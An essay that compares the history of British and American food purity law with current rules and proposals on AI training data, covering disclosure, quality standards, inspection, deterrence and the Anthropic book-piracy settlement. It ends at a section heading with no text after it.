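# What the history of food purity regulation suggests for standards on AI training data

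## Food purity law, training-data rules and the comparison between them

Food purity law governs what a seller may put into food and what the seller must tell the buyer about it. The first English food law, King John's Assize of Bread of 1202, prohibited bakers from bulking out bread with ground peas or beans, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's chronology *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law*. Most features of today's food purity law, from official chemists to ingredient lists, developed in Britain and the United States after 1860, as people began to buy more of their food from strangers.

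Rules on AI training data are only a few years old. Training data is the text, images, code and other material from which an AI model learns. Until recently, developers could choose it freely and tell nobody. The European Union and California now require developers to publish a summary of it, and China has issued standards for the data itself. People debating these rules often borrow terms from food, such as ingredients, contamination and nutrition labels. Food and AI are alike at least in that someone eating a sausage and someone consulting a chatbot both rely on a mixture that another party made out of their sight.

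### Adulteration and misbranding

American law treats the contents of food and the description of food as separate matters. Section 342 of the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* defines adulterated food in two main parts, one on safety and one on value. The safety part covers food containing a poisonous substance that may make it injurious to health, food that is filthy or putrid, and food from premises so insanitary that it may have been contaminated, even if no contamination is found. The value part covers cheating by leaving out a valuable constituent, substituting another substance, hiding damage, or adding anything that makes the food heavier, bulkier or seemingly better than it is. Milk diluted with clean water is therefore adulterated even though the water is harmless.

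Misbranding, defined in the next section of the U.S. Code, concerns how a food is described. A seller misbrands a food by using labelling that is "false or misleading in any particular", by offering it under the name of another food, or by leaving off the ingredient list or nutrition panel that the law requires. In 1924 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about apple cider vinegar, that a label breaks the law if it may deceive, even if it is technically accurate. A wholesome packaged loaf with no ingredient list is misbranded but not adulterated. A sweet containing a poisonous dye is adulterated even if its label is accurate. Margarine in a butter wrapper is both adulterated and misbranded, because the seller has substituted one substance for another and put a false name on it.

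The British *Sale of Food and Drugs Act, 1875*, which the Irish Statute Book still carries, shows how the two offences interact. Anyone who mixed food with something that made it injurious to health faced a fine of up to £50, and up to six months' hard labour for a repeat offence. Selling a customer food that was "not of the nature, substance, and quality" demanded carried a fine of up to £20. Under Section 8, a seller could avoid the second offence, but not the first, by providing a legible label stating that the food was mixed, as long as the addition was harmless and was not meant to bulk out the food fraudulently or hide its poor quality.

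That division also applies well to training data, where people tend to propose disclosure as a remedy for everything. Telling customers that a tenth of the data came from another model may be enough, but a developer that discloses child abuse images in its data has admitted wrongdoing without remedying it.

The American definition of adulteration is also stricter about added poisons than about naturally occurring ones. An added substance makes food adulterated if it *may* render the food injurious, but food containing a natural one stays lawful as long as the quantity would not ordinarily do harm. Training data likewise has some problems that are native to the web and others that somebody introduced on purpose.

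### The tools of food law

Legislators rarely dropped an old regulatory tool when they adopted a new one, so a modern food company must comply with all of them. The table lists the main tools in rough order of appearance. Most of the American dates come from the FDA chronology.

| Tool | Date | What it introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Public analysts | 1860 | Britain lets local authorities appoint chemists to test food; powers to take samples follow in 1872 |
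| Ingredient rules | 1906–07 | The United States prohibits interstate trade in adulterated and misbranded food, then lists seven colours as suitable for use |
| Standards of identity | 1938 | Congress authorises legal recipes that a food must meet to carry a given name; the first cover canned tomatoes, tomato purée and tomato paste |
| Additive approval | 1958 | Makers of new additives must establish that they are safe |
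| Nutrition labels | 1973, 1990 | The FDA introduces a voluntary panel; Congress later makes nutrition labelling compulsory on packaged food |
| Process control | 1973, 1995 | The FDA regulates the heat treatment of low-acid canned food after botulism outbreaks, then the steps of seafood processing |
| Private certification | Late 1990s | Large retailers begin to demand certificates from private auditors |
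| Traceability | 2002 | The EU obliges food businesses to know whom they bought from and which businesses they sold to |

Duncan Campbell writes in *Chemistry World* that Britain's Act of 1872 did not define "adulteration", so one of the first jobs of the Society of Public Analysts, founded in 1874, was to work out what it meant.

Process control monitors how food is made instead of relying on tests of the finished product. A canner cannot test every tin, because testing a tin means opening it. The main form of process control is Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). Under HACCP, a canner identifies where in production a hazard can arise, sets a limit for that step (such as a minimum time at a given temperature), records whether each batch met the limit, and decides in advance what to do with any batch that did not.

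### Training a model, and what goes into it

A language model is a very large set of numbers and a program that uses them. In pretraining, the long first round of training, the developer's software takes a passage of text and has the model assign a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The software then adjusts the numbers so that the model would have given a slightly higher probability to the one that came next. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. Fine-tuning follows, in smaller rounds that use sample answers, human ratings and practice tasks to shape how the model behaves.

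After training, the developer releases the numbers that make up the model, or access to them, but not the data. The comparison with cooking is weaker here, because a chemist can find butterfat in a cake, while a training document survives, if at all, as a slight effect on billions of numbers. Models do memorise some passages well enough to reproduce them, but *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may have memorised a text that nobody can get it to repeat. Failing to extract a passage therefore proves little about whether the model was trained on it.

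Most pretraining text comes from web crawls, which are collections of pages that automated programs copy from the public internet. Developers also license archives from publishers and platforms (Google made such a deal with Reddit in 2024), use what their customers type, pay workers to produce examples, and add synthetic data, which models produce. The provenance of this material is the record of where it came from, who made it and on what terms others may use it. That record is usually good for a licensed archive and poor for a crawl.

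People object to training data on grounds that have little in common:

- Errors and imbalances. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, cited three commercial programs that classified faces by gender. They were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men and had error rates as high as 33% on darker-skinned women.
- Illegal images. LAION-5B, a public index of billions of web pictures that developers used to train image generators, turned out to include links to child sexual abuse material.
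- Private facts, such as an address or a diagnosis that someone once posted or leaked.
- Copied works, which authors, artists and publishers never agreed to supply.
- Planted material. Data poisoning is the placing of material in training data in order to change how the model behaves.

In the terms of food law, planted material and abuse images are like poisons, and errors and machine-generated filler are like watered milk. Copied works and private facts fit neither category, because taking data without permission doesn't make it less useful for training.

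### Four kinds of proposal

Proposals for governing training data differ in what they require of developers. Disclosure proposals require a description of the data, comparable to the ingredient list and nutrition panel on food. The EU and California summaries are descriptions of this kind.

Quality standards go further by setting a condition that the data must meet. Food law does this with standards of identity, such as the one for tomato paste, and with tolerances, which limit how much of a contaminant is allowed. The EU's AI Act requires the training data of high-risk systems, for instance in health care and criminal justice, to be "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors. A canner can measure whether tomato paste is thick enough, but people can disagree about how representative data must be, and for whom. Shen and colleagues consider the wording difficult,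 though not impossible, to satisfy.

Inspection lets someone other than the developer examine the evidence. Under the 1875 Act, an officer who bought a sample had to tell the seller that it would be analysed and offer to divide it into three sealed parts, one for the seller, one for the analyst and one to keep for comparison in case of dispute. An inspector of training data cannot just buy the product and take it to a laboratory. Membership inference tests from a model's behaviour whether a given document was in its training data, but overlap between sources makes the results hard to trust. Serious proposals for inspection would therefore give inspectors access to the data itself, ranging from the right to ask whether it includes a particular document to a copy of the whole set. Such access is closer to the factory inspection that Congress authorised in 1938.

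Under certification, a private body examines the data, or the developer's handling of it, and issues a mark. Food companies call this third-party certification, and they usually pay the body that checks them. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) suggested an early version for data, in which a dataset's web page would carry a symbol like the EU's CE mark. Clicking on the symbol would bring up the dataset's label. The symbol would show that a label existed, but not that anyone had checked the label, which is the purpose of a certificate.

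This list leaves out traceability because every item on it depends on knowing where the data came from. Without that knowledge, a developer can neither describe its data accurately nor show an inspector that the data meets a standard.

### Who drew the comparison

Gebru and colleagues modelled the best-known scheme for documenting data on electronics, not food. Every capacitor comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. They proposed that every dataset should have a similar sheet explaining why it exists, what it contains, how its makers collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for, how they distribute it and who maintains it. They spent about a year revising the questions, partly with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these were grouped in a separate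 section, so the researchers spread them through the form. On lawyers' advice, they also replaced direct questions about compliance with requests for facts from which a reader might infer it.

A datasheet, they wrote, is "not intended to serve as verification or proof of a dataset's composition". It is the dataset maker's own account, so anyone who wants to use it as a regulatory label has to add a way to verify it.

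*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still advises that no training dataset should enter a registry without a datasheet, and *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) turned the datasheet questions into a test sheet for checking what public repositories record. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) counts more than 2,000 citations for the datasheet proposal, but also refers to studies that found such documents often inconsistent or incomplete.

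The Dataset Nutrition Label, published the same year, introduced the comparison with food. Holland and colleagues had run an online survey, which they acknowledged was small, and 74% of respondents said their organisations had no explicit best practices for analysing data before building a model. The team proposed a standard panel of dataset "ingredients" and tested it on records of drug company payments to doctors. Only one of the prototype's seven modules was compulsory, and it listed basic facts such as file size, licence and the share of missing entries. Others showed where the data came from, charted it, or compared it with census figures to reveal hidden links with race. The team considered only tables with fewer than 10,000 rows. A pretraining set has no columns to chart and runs to trillions of words, so the panel does not scale up to it directly.

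The comparison also extends from labels to regulators. For years, some people had called for an "FDA for algorithms", while others had replied that such an agency would bring technological stagnation. In late 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, gathered experts on the FDA and on AI policy, who did not always agree, according to its memo on the meeting. The institute's full study, *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), calls the slogan "a blunt metaphor". It finds that FDA methods translate best to particular applications, where someone can test whether a product is safe and works, and poorly to general models, whose possible harms nobody can list in advance. It still recommends that developers at least document general models and their training data, so that others can evaluate the products they build on them.

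That study deals mostly with the FDA's regulation of medicines. A drug company must prove to the agency that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. Food makers generally do not need such approval, although the maker of a new additive must establish its safety. An "FDA for AI" modeled on food regulation would therefore be much weaker than one modeled on drug regulation.

*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 student note in the *Washington University Law Review*, contrasts two 1906 laws. Under the food and drug law, officials acted mainly on products already on sale, while under the meat inspection law, federal inspectors worked in the plants continuously. The note also faults California's vetoed 2024 AI safety bill for classifying models by inputs (computing power and cost) and ignoring what the models could do. The same criticism could also be made of rules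 on training data, which is another input.

By then the nutrition label had drawn criticism. The historian Xaq Frohlich, writing in Time in 2024, argued that labels inform people but can also forestall tougher regulation. In January 2026 Shen and colleagues cited the food label as a warning rather than a model, because it had raised high hopes with little enforcement to back them.

### Goods that buyers cannot judge

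Both markets are hard to police because purity is what economists call a credence good, one whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. A shopper can judge an apple's colour before paying and its taste after biting it, but may never learn whether the grower sprayed it with something harmful. Unless somebody credible checks, the buyer has no reason to pay extra for a quality that any seller can claim, and the honest seller bears the cost of providing it and gets nothing back.

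Under the 1875 Act, any purchaser could have an article tested by the public analyst for no more than ten shillings and sixpence. Chatbot users have no equivalent service. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, they cannot tell whether the cause is bad data, the training method or chance. Even an expert cannot find out, by questioning the model at length, whether the people described in its training data gave their consent.

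A checker is of little use unless sellers fear the result. The standard rule of deterrence, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker's work on crime in the 1960s, says that a seller who cares only about money will cheat when

*g* > *p* × *F*

where *g* is the gain from cheating, *p* the chance of getting caught and punished, and *F* the penalty. Take the £20 maximum of 1875 and suppose that one cheat in twenty gets caught. The expected penalty is £1, and any grocer with more than £1 to gain will water the milk. To deter a gain of £5, Parliament would have had to raise the fine above £100, or the local authority would have had to catch more than one cheat in four.

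All three terms look unfavourable for training data. Detection is difficult, so *p* is low. As for *F*, the AI Now Institute observes that big technology companies often treat fines as a routine business expense. The gain from concealment is also larger than the cost of cleaning up the data, because a candid description may give evidence to people who want to sue. Gebru and colleagues mentioned legal exposure as a drawback of datasheets when they were still voluntary. Drug regulation avoids these problems because a company has to apply to the FDA, which makes scrutiny almost certain, and loses the whole market if it cannot satisfy the agency.

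The rule leaves out conscience, reputation and prison, which also keep some sellers honest. It is still a fair first test of any proposal, because a disclosure duty with a small *p* and a small *F* depends almost entirely on the goodwill of the people it applies to.

### Who stands where

A food manufacturer buys from farmers and sells to households. An AI developer is in the same middle position, with data suppliers on one side and the public on the other. Much of the confusion about "nutrition labels for AI" comes from mixing up information meant for developers with information meant for the public. Datasheets are for the "creators" and "consumers" of a dataset, and those consumers are developers. Holland's label was for data specialists, so despite its name it is more like the specification that comes with a bakery's flour than the nutrition panel on a loaf of bread. The EU and California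 summaries are for the public, as that panel is.

Food law lets a seller pass responsibility back to the supplier. In 1875, a shopkeeper could escape conviction by proving that the goods came with a written warranty, that he had no reason to doubt it, and that he sold them unchanged. A developer that licensed an archive could ask for a similar warranty, but it would fail the last condition because training changes the data beyond recognition. Data from a web crawl has no seller to give a warranty.

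The food consumer also has no single counterpart in AI. The AI Now Institute distinguishes the users of an AI system, who procure it, from its subjects, the people they use it on. For example, an employer buys screening software and uses it on job applicants. Hospitals and school canteens similarly buy food for other people to eat, but this arrangement is the exception in food.

Authors and the people described in training data have no close counterpart in food. Farmers come closest, but they sold their wheat. A novelist whose book a developer copied objects to the lack of permission and payment, even though the book may have been among the best material in the data. Someone whose medical history turns up in a crawl wants it removed, whether or not it is accurate. Gebru and colleagues found a precedent for such people in medicine, where participants in a drug trial must consent. Their datasheet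 therefore includes questions about whether the people in the data were notified, whether they agreed, and whether they can change their minds.

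## Historical case records: how food scandals became law

In both Britain and the United States, the exposure of food scandals often came decades before an enforceable law, and food producers who wanted to restrain their rivals helped to bring the laws about. The usual account is faster and simpler. Somebody exposes a horror, the public is disgusted and the legislature acts. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center's *The Pure Food and Drug Act* gives the American version, in which Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* caused outrage in 1906 and Congress responded.

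### Britain, 1820 to 1875

Britain's early food laws covered one food at a time, and some existed mainly to protect tax revenue. *Sophistication Detected* (1991), a history of milk adulteration, notes that the Board of Excise policed tea, coffee, tobacco and hops. Such laws were easy to get round. In the 1720s Parliament banned dealers in tea from faking it, but according to a later Medical Officer of Health for the City of London, the people who made the false leaves avoided the ban by arranging not to be "dealers in tea".

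In 1820 Frederick Accum, a German chemist working in London, published *A Treatise on Adulterations of Food, and Culinary Poisons*. He explained how to test for lead in wine and copper in pickles, and named traders the courts had already convicted. The first thousand copies sold within a month. Accum left for Germany the following year, after the Royal Institution accused him of tearing pages out of its library books. Parliament tightened the rules on bread in 1822 and 1836 but passed no general food law until 1860.

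Arthur Hill Hassall, a physician, moved to London in 1850 and thought something was wrong with the ground coffee. A Chancellor of the Exchequer had told the House of Commons, on the authority of three eminent chemists, that neither chemistry nor any other method could detect chicory in coffee. Hassall tried a microscope. Chicory root keeps its cell structure after roasting and grinding, and its cells look quite different from those of a coffee bean. Of the 34 coffees in his first series for the medical journal *The Lancet*, 31 contained chicory, and some contained very little coffee.

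When Thomas Wakley, the editor of *The Lancet*, approached Hassall, he insisted that they print the name and address of everyone who sold them a sample, whether or not it was pure. He thought exposure would do no good otherwise. *The Lancet* printed these details for hundreds of manufacturers and tradesmen from 1851 to 1854, and Hassall collected the reports in *Food Adulterations* (1855). Naming the honest sellers rewarded them and let readers see how common adulteration was, which they could not learn from Accum's list of convicted sellers.

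Besides adulterated coffee, Hassall reported red lead in cayenne pepper, copper salts in pickles and arsenite of copper, a green pigment, in sweets. He wrote that hardly a year went by without several cases of poisoning by coloured confectionery. He also found that food supplied under contract to workhouses, barracks and hospitals was worse than food from shops, because the boards in charge liked below-market prices and seldom asked how contractors managed them.

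Most traders kept adulterating food until they thought a prosecution likely, according to *Sophistication Detected*, but the furore obliged the government to appoint a select committee of MPs. An account on The Victorian Web quotes the committee's conclusion that "adulteration widely prevails". The committee finished in 1856, but Parliament did not act for another four years because many legislators believed in free trade and disliked interfering with grocers.

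In October 1858, a sweet-maker in Bradford sent to a druggist for "daft", the trade's name for the powdered gypsum that confectioners added to save on sugar. The druggist's assistant went to the wrong cask and supplied white arsenic instead. About twenty people died from the peppermint lozenges made with it, and some two hundred fell ill. Prosecutors brought manslaughter charges, but nobody was convicted. The arsenic got in by mistake, but the sweet-maker had meant to add gypsum, and the case showed how such ordinary cheating could turn lethal when nobody checked what went into the mixture.

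Parliament finally passed a general Act in 1860, but it failed. Local authorities could appoint an analyst but did not have to. The analyst could not take samples and had to wait for a customer to bring in suspicious food and pay for the test. To convict someone of selling food with a harmful ingredient, the prosecutor had to prove that the seller knew about it, and the maximum fine was £5. In the deterrence rule, *p* was close to zero and *F* was small.

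The Act of 1872 let officials take samples themselves, so enforcement no longer depended on a customer's suspicion. The Medical Officer of Health for Clerkenwell, a London district, reported that the district appointed an analyst within months at £100 a year, with no fees per test, and made one of its sanitary inspectors responsible for the Act.

By April 1874 so many shopkeepers had complained of hardship under the Act that the government promised another select committee, according to Hansard, the official record of debates. In July The Spectator summarised the committee's findings, which were that the Act had greatly reduced adulteration and that what remained was done to "cheat the consumer, rather than to poison him". But the Act was only two years old, and witnesses had told the committee that many local analysts were incompetent, so the analysts' results are weak evidence of a trend.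 Within days of the findings, the minister told the Commons about a large deputation that wanted fewer prosecutions until Parliament had amended the law.

Prosecutors complained that they had to prove food was injurious or "adulterated". Where some mixing had become customary, defendants could pay expert witnesses to dispute what "adulterated" meant. The Act of 1875 let prosecutors show instead that customers had not got what they asked for. The London medical officer called this a great benefit to the public in clear-cut cases. In doubtful cases, the courts had to decide how much preservative a buyer had implicitly agreed to. Ministers did not issue detailed rules on preservatives until 1925, some forty years after preservatives came into general use.

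The 1875 Act also allowed more officials to take samples. According to its text in the Irish Statute Book, health officers, market inspectors and any police constable acting for the local authority could now buy them. Analysts had to report every quarter, and local authorities had to send the reports to central government once a year.

Local authorities stayed in charge of appointing analysts, despite some opposition. In May 1875 the MP Sandford told the Commons that in some small boroughs the "very worst sinners" were the town councillors, and other members shouted "No, no". Sandford wanted county magistrates to appoint the analysts instead, but the larger boroughs kept the power. The government could now compel an authority to appoint an analyst. In March 1876, when 34 counties and 42 boroughs had analysts, the minister said he had seen nothing to persuade him that it was time to compel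 the rest.

### The United States to 1906

American cities had their own early scandal over swill milk. Distilleries in and around New York kept cows in sheds next door and fed them the hot waste from the stills. The milk was thin and bluish, so dealers thickened it and sold it as country milk. Robert Hartley, a temperance campaigner, attacked the trade in a book in 1842. In 1858 *Frank Leslie's Illustrated Newspaper* printed drawings of the diseased cows. The city's aldermen investigated but largely sided with the dairies. The state legislature did not act against the milk until 1862.

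State food laws multiplied later in the century. In an overview of American food and drug regulation, the economist Marc Law attributes this partly to new products such as margarine, glucose and canned food, which shoppers did not understand and established producers did not want. Chemistry gave manufacturers cheaper substitutes that buyers could not taste, but it also gave officials ways to detect them.

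Federal law remained piecemeal. Congress dealt with imported medicines in 1848, margarine in 1886, meat for export in 1891 and imported tea in 1897. Forte (1966) points out in *The Food and Drug Administration and the Economic Adulteration of Foods* that an 1890 law on adulterated food in general applied only to imports.

Harvey Wiley, chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture from 1883, spent more than twenty years trying to get a broader law passed. He published analyses of adulterated food, tested preservatives on volunteers and courted women's clubs, state chemists and sympathetic manufacturers. The FDA's chronology records more than 100 food and drug bills in the 25 years after 1880. Most interested parties opposed fraud but disagreed about which products were fraudulent. Distillers of straight whiskey, for example, thought blended whiskey was fraudulent, and the blenders disagreed.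 Law concludes that such disputes over details made it hard to assemble a majority.

In 1905 Samuel Hopkins Adams began a series in *Collier's Weekly* on the dangers of patent medicines, the secret-formula remedies that anyone could buy. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* ran as a serial in a socialist newspaper that year and was published as a book in late February 1906. The Senate had already passed the food and drug bill on 21 February, by 63 votes to 4. The novel had a clearer effect on meat regulation. President Theodore Roosevelt sent investigators to the Chicago packing houses, and their report helped him push a meat inspection law through Congress. He signed both Acts on 30 June.

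Meat inspectors now had to examine animals before and after slaughter. The general food law depended on labels and prosecutions, and Congress had not defined what each food was supposed to be. Open Casebook's *Food Safety*, a teaching text, says this made it extremely difficult to prove that a food was adulterated. The British had faced much the same problem before 1875.

Patent medicines, the subject of the *Collier's* series, largely escaped the law. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that it did not cover false claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress amended the law the next year to cover such claims, but prosecutors then had to prove that the seller intended to defraud, and they usually could not.

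### Who wanted the laws

Economists explain food purity laws in two ways. Legislators may have been repairing a market in which buyers could not tell good food from bad, or established producers may have wanted a law to hamper their competitors. *Understanding the Rise of Regulation during the Progressive Era* (Law, 2024) reviews the evidence for both explanations, and that evidence differs from law to law.

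Margarine is the clearest case of a food law protecting producers from competition. The 1886 Act required manufacturers to stamp their product, which helped shoppers who wanted butter. But Congress also taxed every pound at two cents and charged manufacturers $600 a year, wholesalers $480 and retailers $48. The tax and fees gave shoppers no information and made margarine more expensive, which is what the dairy farmers who lobbied for the Act wanted.

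General state pure food laws look different. Makers of traditional foods supported them too, but that doesn't show whether the laws served to block competition or to inform buyers, since an honest maple syrup producer gains from accurate labels on glucose either way. Prices and purchases are more informative, because a law that merely shuts out substitutes should leave people paying more and buying less, while a law that makes labels believable should make them more willing to buy. *The Origins of State Pure Food Regulation* (Law, 2003) compared the two explanations using state data on food prices and consumption, and found that the information problem fitted better. States with more traditional food makers and more of the kind of consumers who worried about purity were also more likely to pass such laws.

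Scholars explain the 1906 federal law in different ways. Gabriel Kolko thought that large national manufacturers used it against small local ones. Clayton Coppin and Jack High emphasized Wiley, who needed work for his bureau and built alliances to get it. Law and his fellow economist Gary Libecap found a mixture of bureaucratic, producer and consumer interests, none of which explained the outcome alone. They argued that the press brought consumers in at the last minute and mostly affected when Congress acted. This gives the press a smaller role than the popular account does, and it fits the Senate vote better.

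The groups that may have sought meat inspection include local butchers who feared cheap refrigerated beef from Chicago and Chicago packers who wanted a government stamp to help their exports. Inspection could benefit both groups and still leave the public better off. Law cites work by Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode, who found that the big packers frequently sold diseased meat. They estimated that eradicating Texas fever, a cattle disease, returned nine to twenty times its cost.

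### Does scandal cause law?

All three main federal food and drug laws of the twentieth century followed something like a crisis, as Law observes: the journalism of 1905–06, a poisonous medicine in 1937, and the thalidomide birth defects before the amendments of 1962. Open Casebook adds the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011, which came after outbreaks from spinach, peanut butter and cookie dough. But this list was made by starting from the laws and looking back for a scandal, and a large country with many newspapers will nearly always have one.

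The link between scandal and law looks weaker when we start from the scandals, because several led to no law. Accum's book sold out but did not change general law. In 1849 a great many children died at a home for paupers in Tooting, near London. Doctors mostly blamed cholera, but Hassall wrote that the inquest, with Wakley as coroner, had also found the children's oatmeal heavily cut with barley meal. No food law followed these deaths or the yearly poisonings by sweets. In the 1930s the FDA itself assembled the "Chamber of Horrors", an exhibition of dangerous and fraudulent products that its education officer turned into a book. The exhibition was meant to help pass a bill, but the bill remained stalled.

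| Problem | Exposure | First law against it | Workable law | Years from exposure to workable law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adulterated food, Britain | 1820, Accum | 1860 | 1875 | 55 |
| Swill milk, New York | 1842, Hartley | 1862 | 1862 at the earliest | 20 or more |
| False cures, United States | 1905, *Collier's* | 1906 | 1938 | 33 |
| Untested new drugs, United States | 1937, Elixir Sulfanilamide | 1938 | 1938 | 1 |

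The last column involves some judgement about what counts as workable, and counting from Hassall would give Britain 24 years instead of 55. The one-year case still stands out. Massengill, a Tennessee company, had dissolved a sulfa drug in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The deaths came close together and had one obvious cause. The FDA's bill had been before Congress for years, so legislators had something ready to pass. The disaster also changed the bill. Law notes that earlier versions had not required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

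Lead in snuff or copper in pickles harmed people slowly, and no coroner could trace a death to a particular jar. Most complaints about training data more closely resemble this kind of harm, which is gradual and hard to trace to a single source.

This pattern comes from a handful of cases that historians remember because they were disasters or because they led to laws. Estimating the chance that a scandal will produce a law would require a list of comparable scandals, including the forgotten ones. Even the famous cases don't show what would have happened without the scandal. The food bill that passed the Senate by 63 votes to 4 might have become law in 1906 or 1907 even if Sinclair had never gone to Chicago.

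### The training-data record

Outsiders have also exposed much of what the public knows about bad training data. Academic researchers found the links to abuse images in LAION-5B, whose makers then withdrew it. In August 2023 the journalist Alex Reisner identified more than 170,000 books in Books3, a collection of pirated texts that several developers had used. Authors' lawsuits revealed more, because a court can order a company to hand over its internal records. An ordinary researcher, like the analyst of 1860, has to wait for somebody to bring in a sample.

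New law did not simply follow these exposures. The European Parliament voted for a public summary of copyrighted training data in June 2023, two months before Reisner's findings. EU negotiators settled the main terms of the AI Act that December, less than two weeks before the findings on LAION-5B came out. The public release of ChatGPT in late 2022 more likely prompted these steps than either set of findings did. California's disclosure law came after both, in 2024, but the timing alone does not show that the findings led to it.

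The largest penalty so far came under existing law. In 2024 three authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, over pirated copies of their books (Bartz v. Anthropic). The company had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries, including LibGen and PiLiMi (AI Law Wiki, 2026). JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) reports that in June 2025 Judge William Alsup distinguished books a company has legally bought, which it may use for training, from pirated ones.

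Alsup objected to how Anthropic had obtained the books. A butcher who makes sausages from a stolen pig has committed a crime, but the pork is still good and the sausages don't violate food law. Similarly, a developer could satisfy the ruling by buying a copy of every book and training on the same words, and users of the model would notice no difference.

Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Pawlak's *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court* (2026) reports that a second judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, overruled all 53 objections and gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) calls it the first major copyright settlement in AI. According to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), the settlement covers 482,460 works and owners claimed for 440,490 of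 them, or 91%, whereas fewer than one in ten eligible people typically claim in a class action. After lawyers' fees and costs, each claimed work should bring in about $3,127.

Whether $1.5 billion is a lot depends on the comparison. American copyright law allows damages from $750 per work up to $150,000 for deliberate infringement. For all the works on the list, the total would be between about $362 million and $72 billion, so both sides had reason to avoid a trial. The judge thought that objectors who wanted more had underrated the risk of losing, according to CADE's *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors* (2026). But investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in the month it announced the deal, so the payment was less than 1% of the company's worth. A developer that expected no worse outcome might still decide that the books were worth the money.

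Other developers could end up paying more than Anthropic, or nothing at all. The settlement sets no precedent, as The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* stresses, and about 100 authors and publishers who opted out have brought their own suits. Within six weeks of the approval, three law firms outside the official legal team had appealed over their exclusion from the lawyers' fees, two of them jointly as representatives of the publishers. A class member had also filed a notice of appeal over the exclusion of unregistered books, among other complaints.

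The exclusion of unregistered books shows whom copyright law protects. A pirated book counted only if somebody had registered its copyright in time, so many authors whose books Anthropic had downloaded got nothing. Some blamed publishers for neglecting the paperwork. Britain's excise officers looked for chicory because the Treasury taxed coffee, and they had no such reason to check untaxed foods. Copyright owners likewise have no reason to sue over false, biased or poisoned data unless they also own it.

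Producers have interests here too, as they did in 1906. Where a publishing contract is still in force, the publisher takes half of the payment by default. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list, and Writer Beware estimates Bloomsbury's share at about $21 million. Publishers with large catalogues gain from a rule that developers must pay for books, and a developer with billions to spend can afford to pay more easily than a university or a start-up can. By Law's reasoning, these interests are a reason to check who else benefits from the rule, but they don't make it a bad rule.

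The settlement also produced a list of titles, which is more detail than a training-data summary normally gives and is in keeping with Wakley's practice of publishing names. The list covers eligible books that Anthropic downloaded, but it does not show what Claude was trained on.

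## Rulemaking records: who decides what counts as pure

A purity law has to define the pure product, and whoever writes the definition also decides which producers are cheating. The 1886 American act that taxed margarine began by defining butter, which had to be made from milk or cream but could contain salt and "additional coloring matter". Dairies needed that allowance because butter is pale in winter, when cows eat hay, and customers liked it yellow. In 1902 Congress treated the same dye as close to fraud in margarine, although it was customary in butter. It raised the tax on margarine dyed yellow to ten cents a pound and cut the tax on white margarine to a quarter of a cent.

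Margarine makers responded by selling white margarine with a packet of dye for buyers to knead in at home. Congress did not repeal the tax until 1950. By then most margarine contained American cottonseed and soybean oil, so dairy farmers faced opposition from other farmers.

Filled milk, which is skimmed milk with vegetable oil in place of the butterfat, fared worse. Congress barred it from interstate trade in 1923 and declared it adulterated, injurious to health and a fraud on the public. The Carolene Products Company, which used coconut oil, argued that its product was wholesome and honestly labelled. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in 1938. Congress had heard evidence that filled milk lacked vitamins found in butterfat and that sellers passed it off as ordinary milk. The Court would not strike down a commercial law that had some rational basis.

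The company also sold a version with added vitamins A and D, which dealt with the health objection. In 1944 the Court upheld the ban again, because buyers might still confuse the product with evaporated milk. The legal scholar Geoffrey Miller later described the ban as the work of dairy interests. The second case supports this view better than the first, because a prominent label could have prevented the confusion. The ban lasted until 1972, when a federal judge in Illinois found it irrational as applied to Carolene's successor, since shops were by then freely selling other imitation milks.

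### The jam recipe

In the early 1930s the government went to court over Bred Spred, a product that looked like jam but had about half the usual fruit. The government lost because the 1906 law set no recipe for jam, and the appeals court would not enforce the one that households and reputable manufacturers followed. A congressional committee complained about such defeats when it proposed the 1938 Act, which let officials write standards of identity. The standard for jam required 45 parts of fruit by weight to 55 parts of sugar. According to the committee, housewives used equal parts, so the standard let factories use a little less fruit than home cooks did.

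In 1950 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Iowa applied the recipe in *United States v. 30 Cases*. Officials had seized jars of "Leader Brand" strawberry, peach and apricot fruit spread. Each batch contained 100 pounds of fruit, 100 pounds of sugar, 68.5 pounds of corn syrup, 170 pounds of pectin solution and some citric acid, so fruit made up less than a quarter of the mixture before cooking. The label listed every ingredient in order of quantity and did not use the word "jam". The judge found the spread wholesome, nutritious and much cheaper than jam.

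The manufacturer still lost. Grocers shelved the spread with the jams, and some invoices and advertisements called it jam or preserves. One of the company's own witnesses insisted that he could easily tell it from strawberry jam, then failed under cross-examination. The judge ruled that the spread "purported" to be jam and had to meet the jam standard. An accurate label was no defence, because otherwise any maker could escape a standard by stating on the label how its product differed. The judge also thought that shoppers had become "less wary and more credulous" because they had come to rely on standardised foods since 1938.

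The following year the Supreme Court let a similar product with 25% fruit stay on sale because its label said "imitation jam". Manufacturers could therefore sell a cheaper recipe, but only under a name that few of them wanted.

### From recipes to labels

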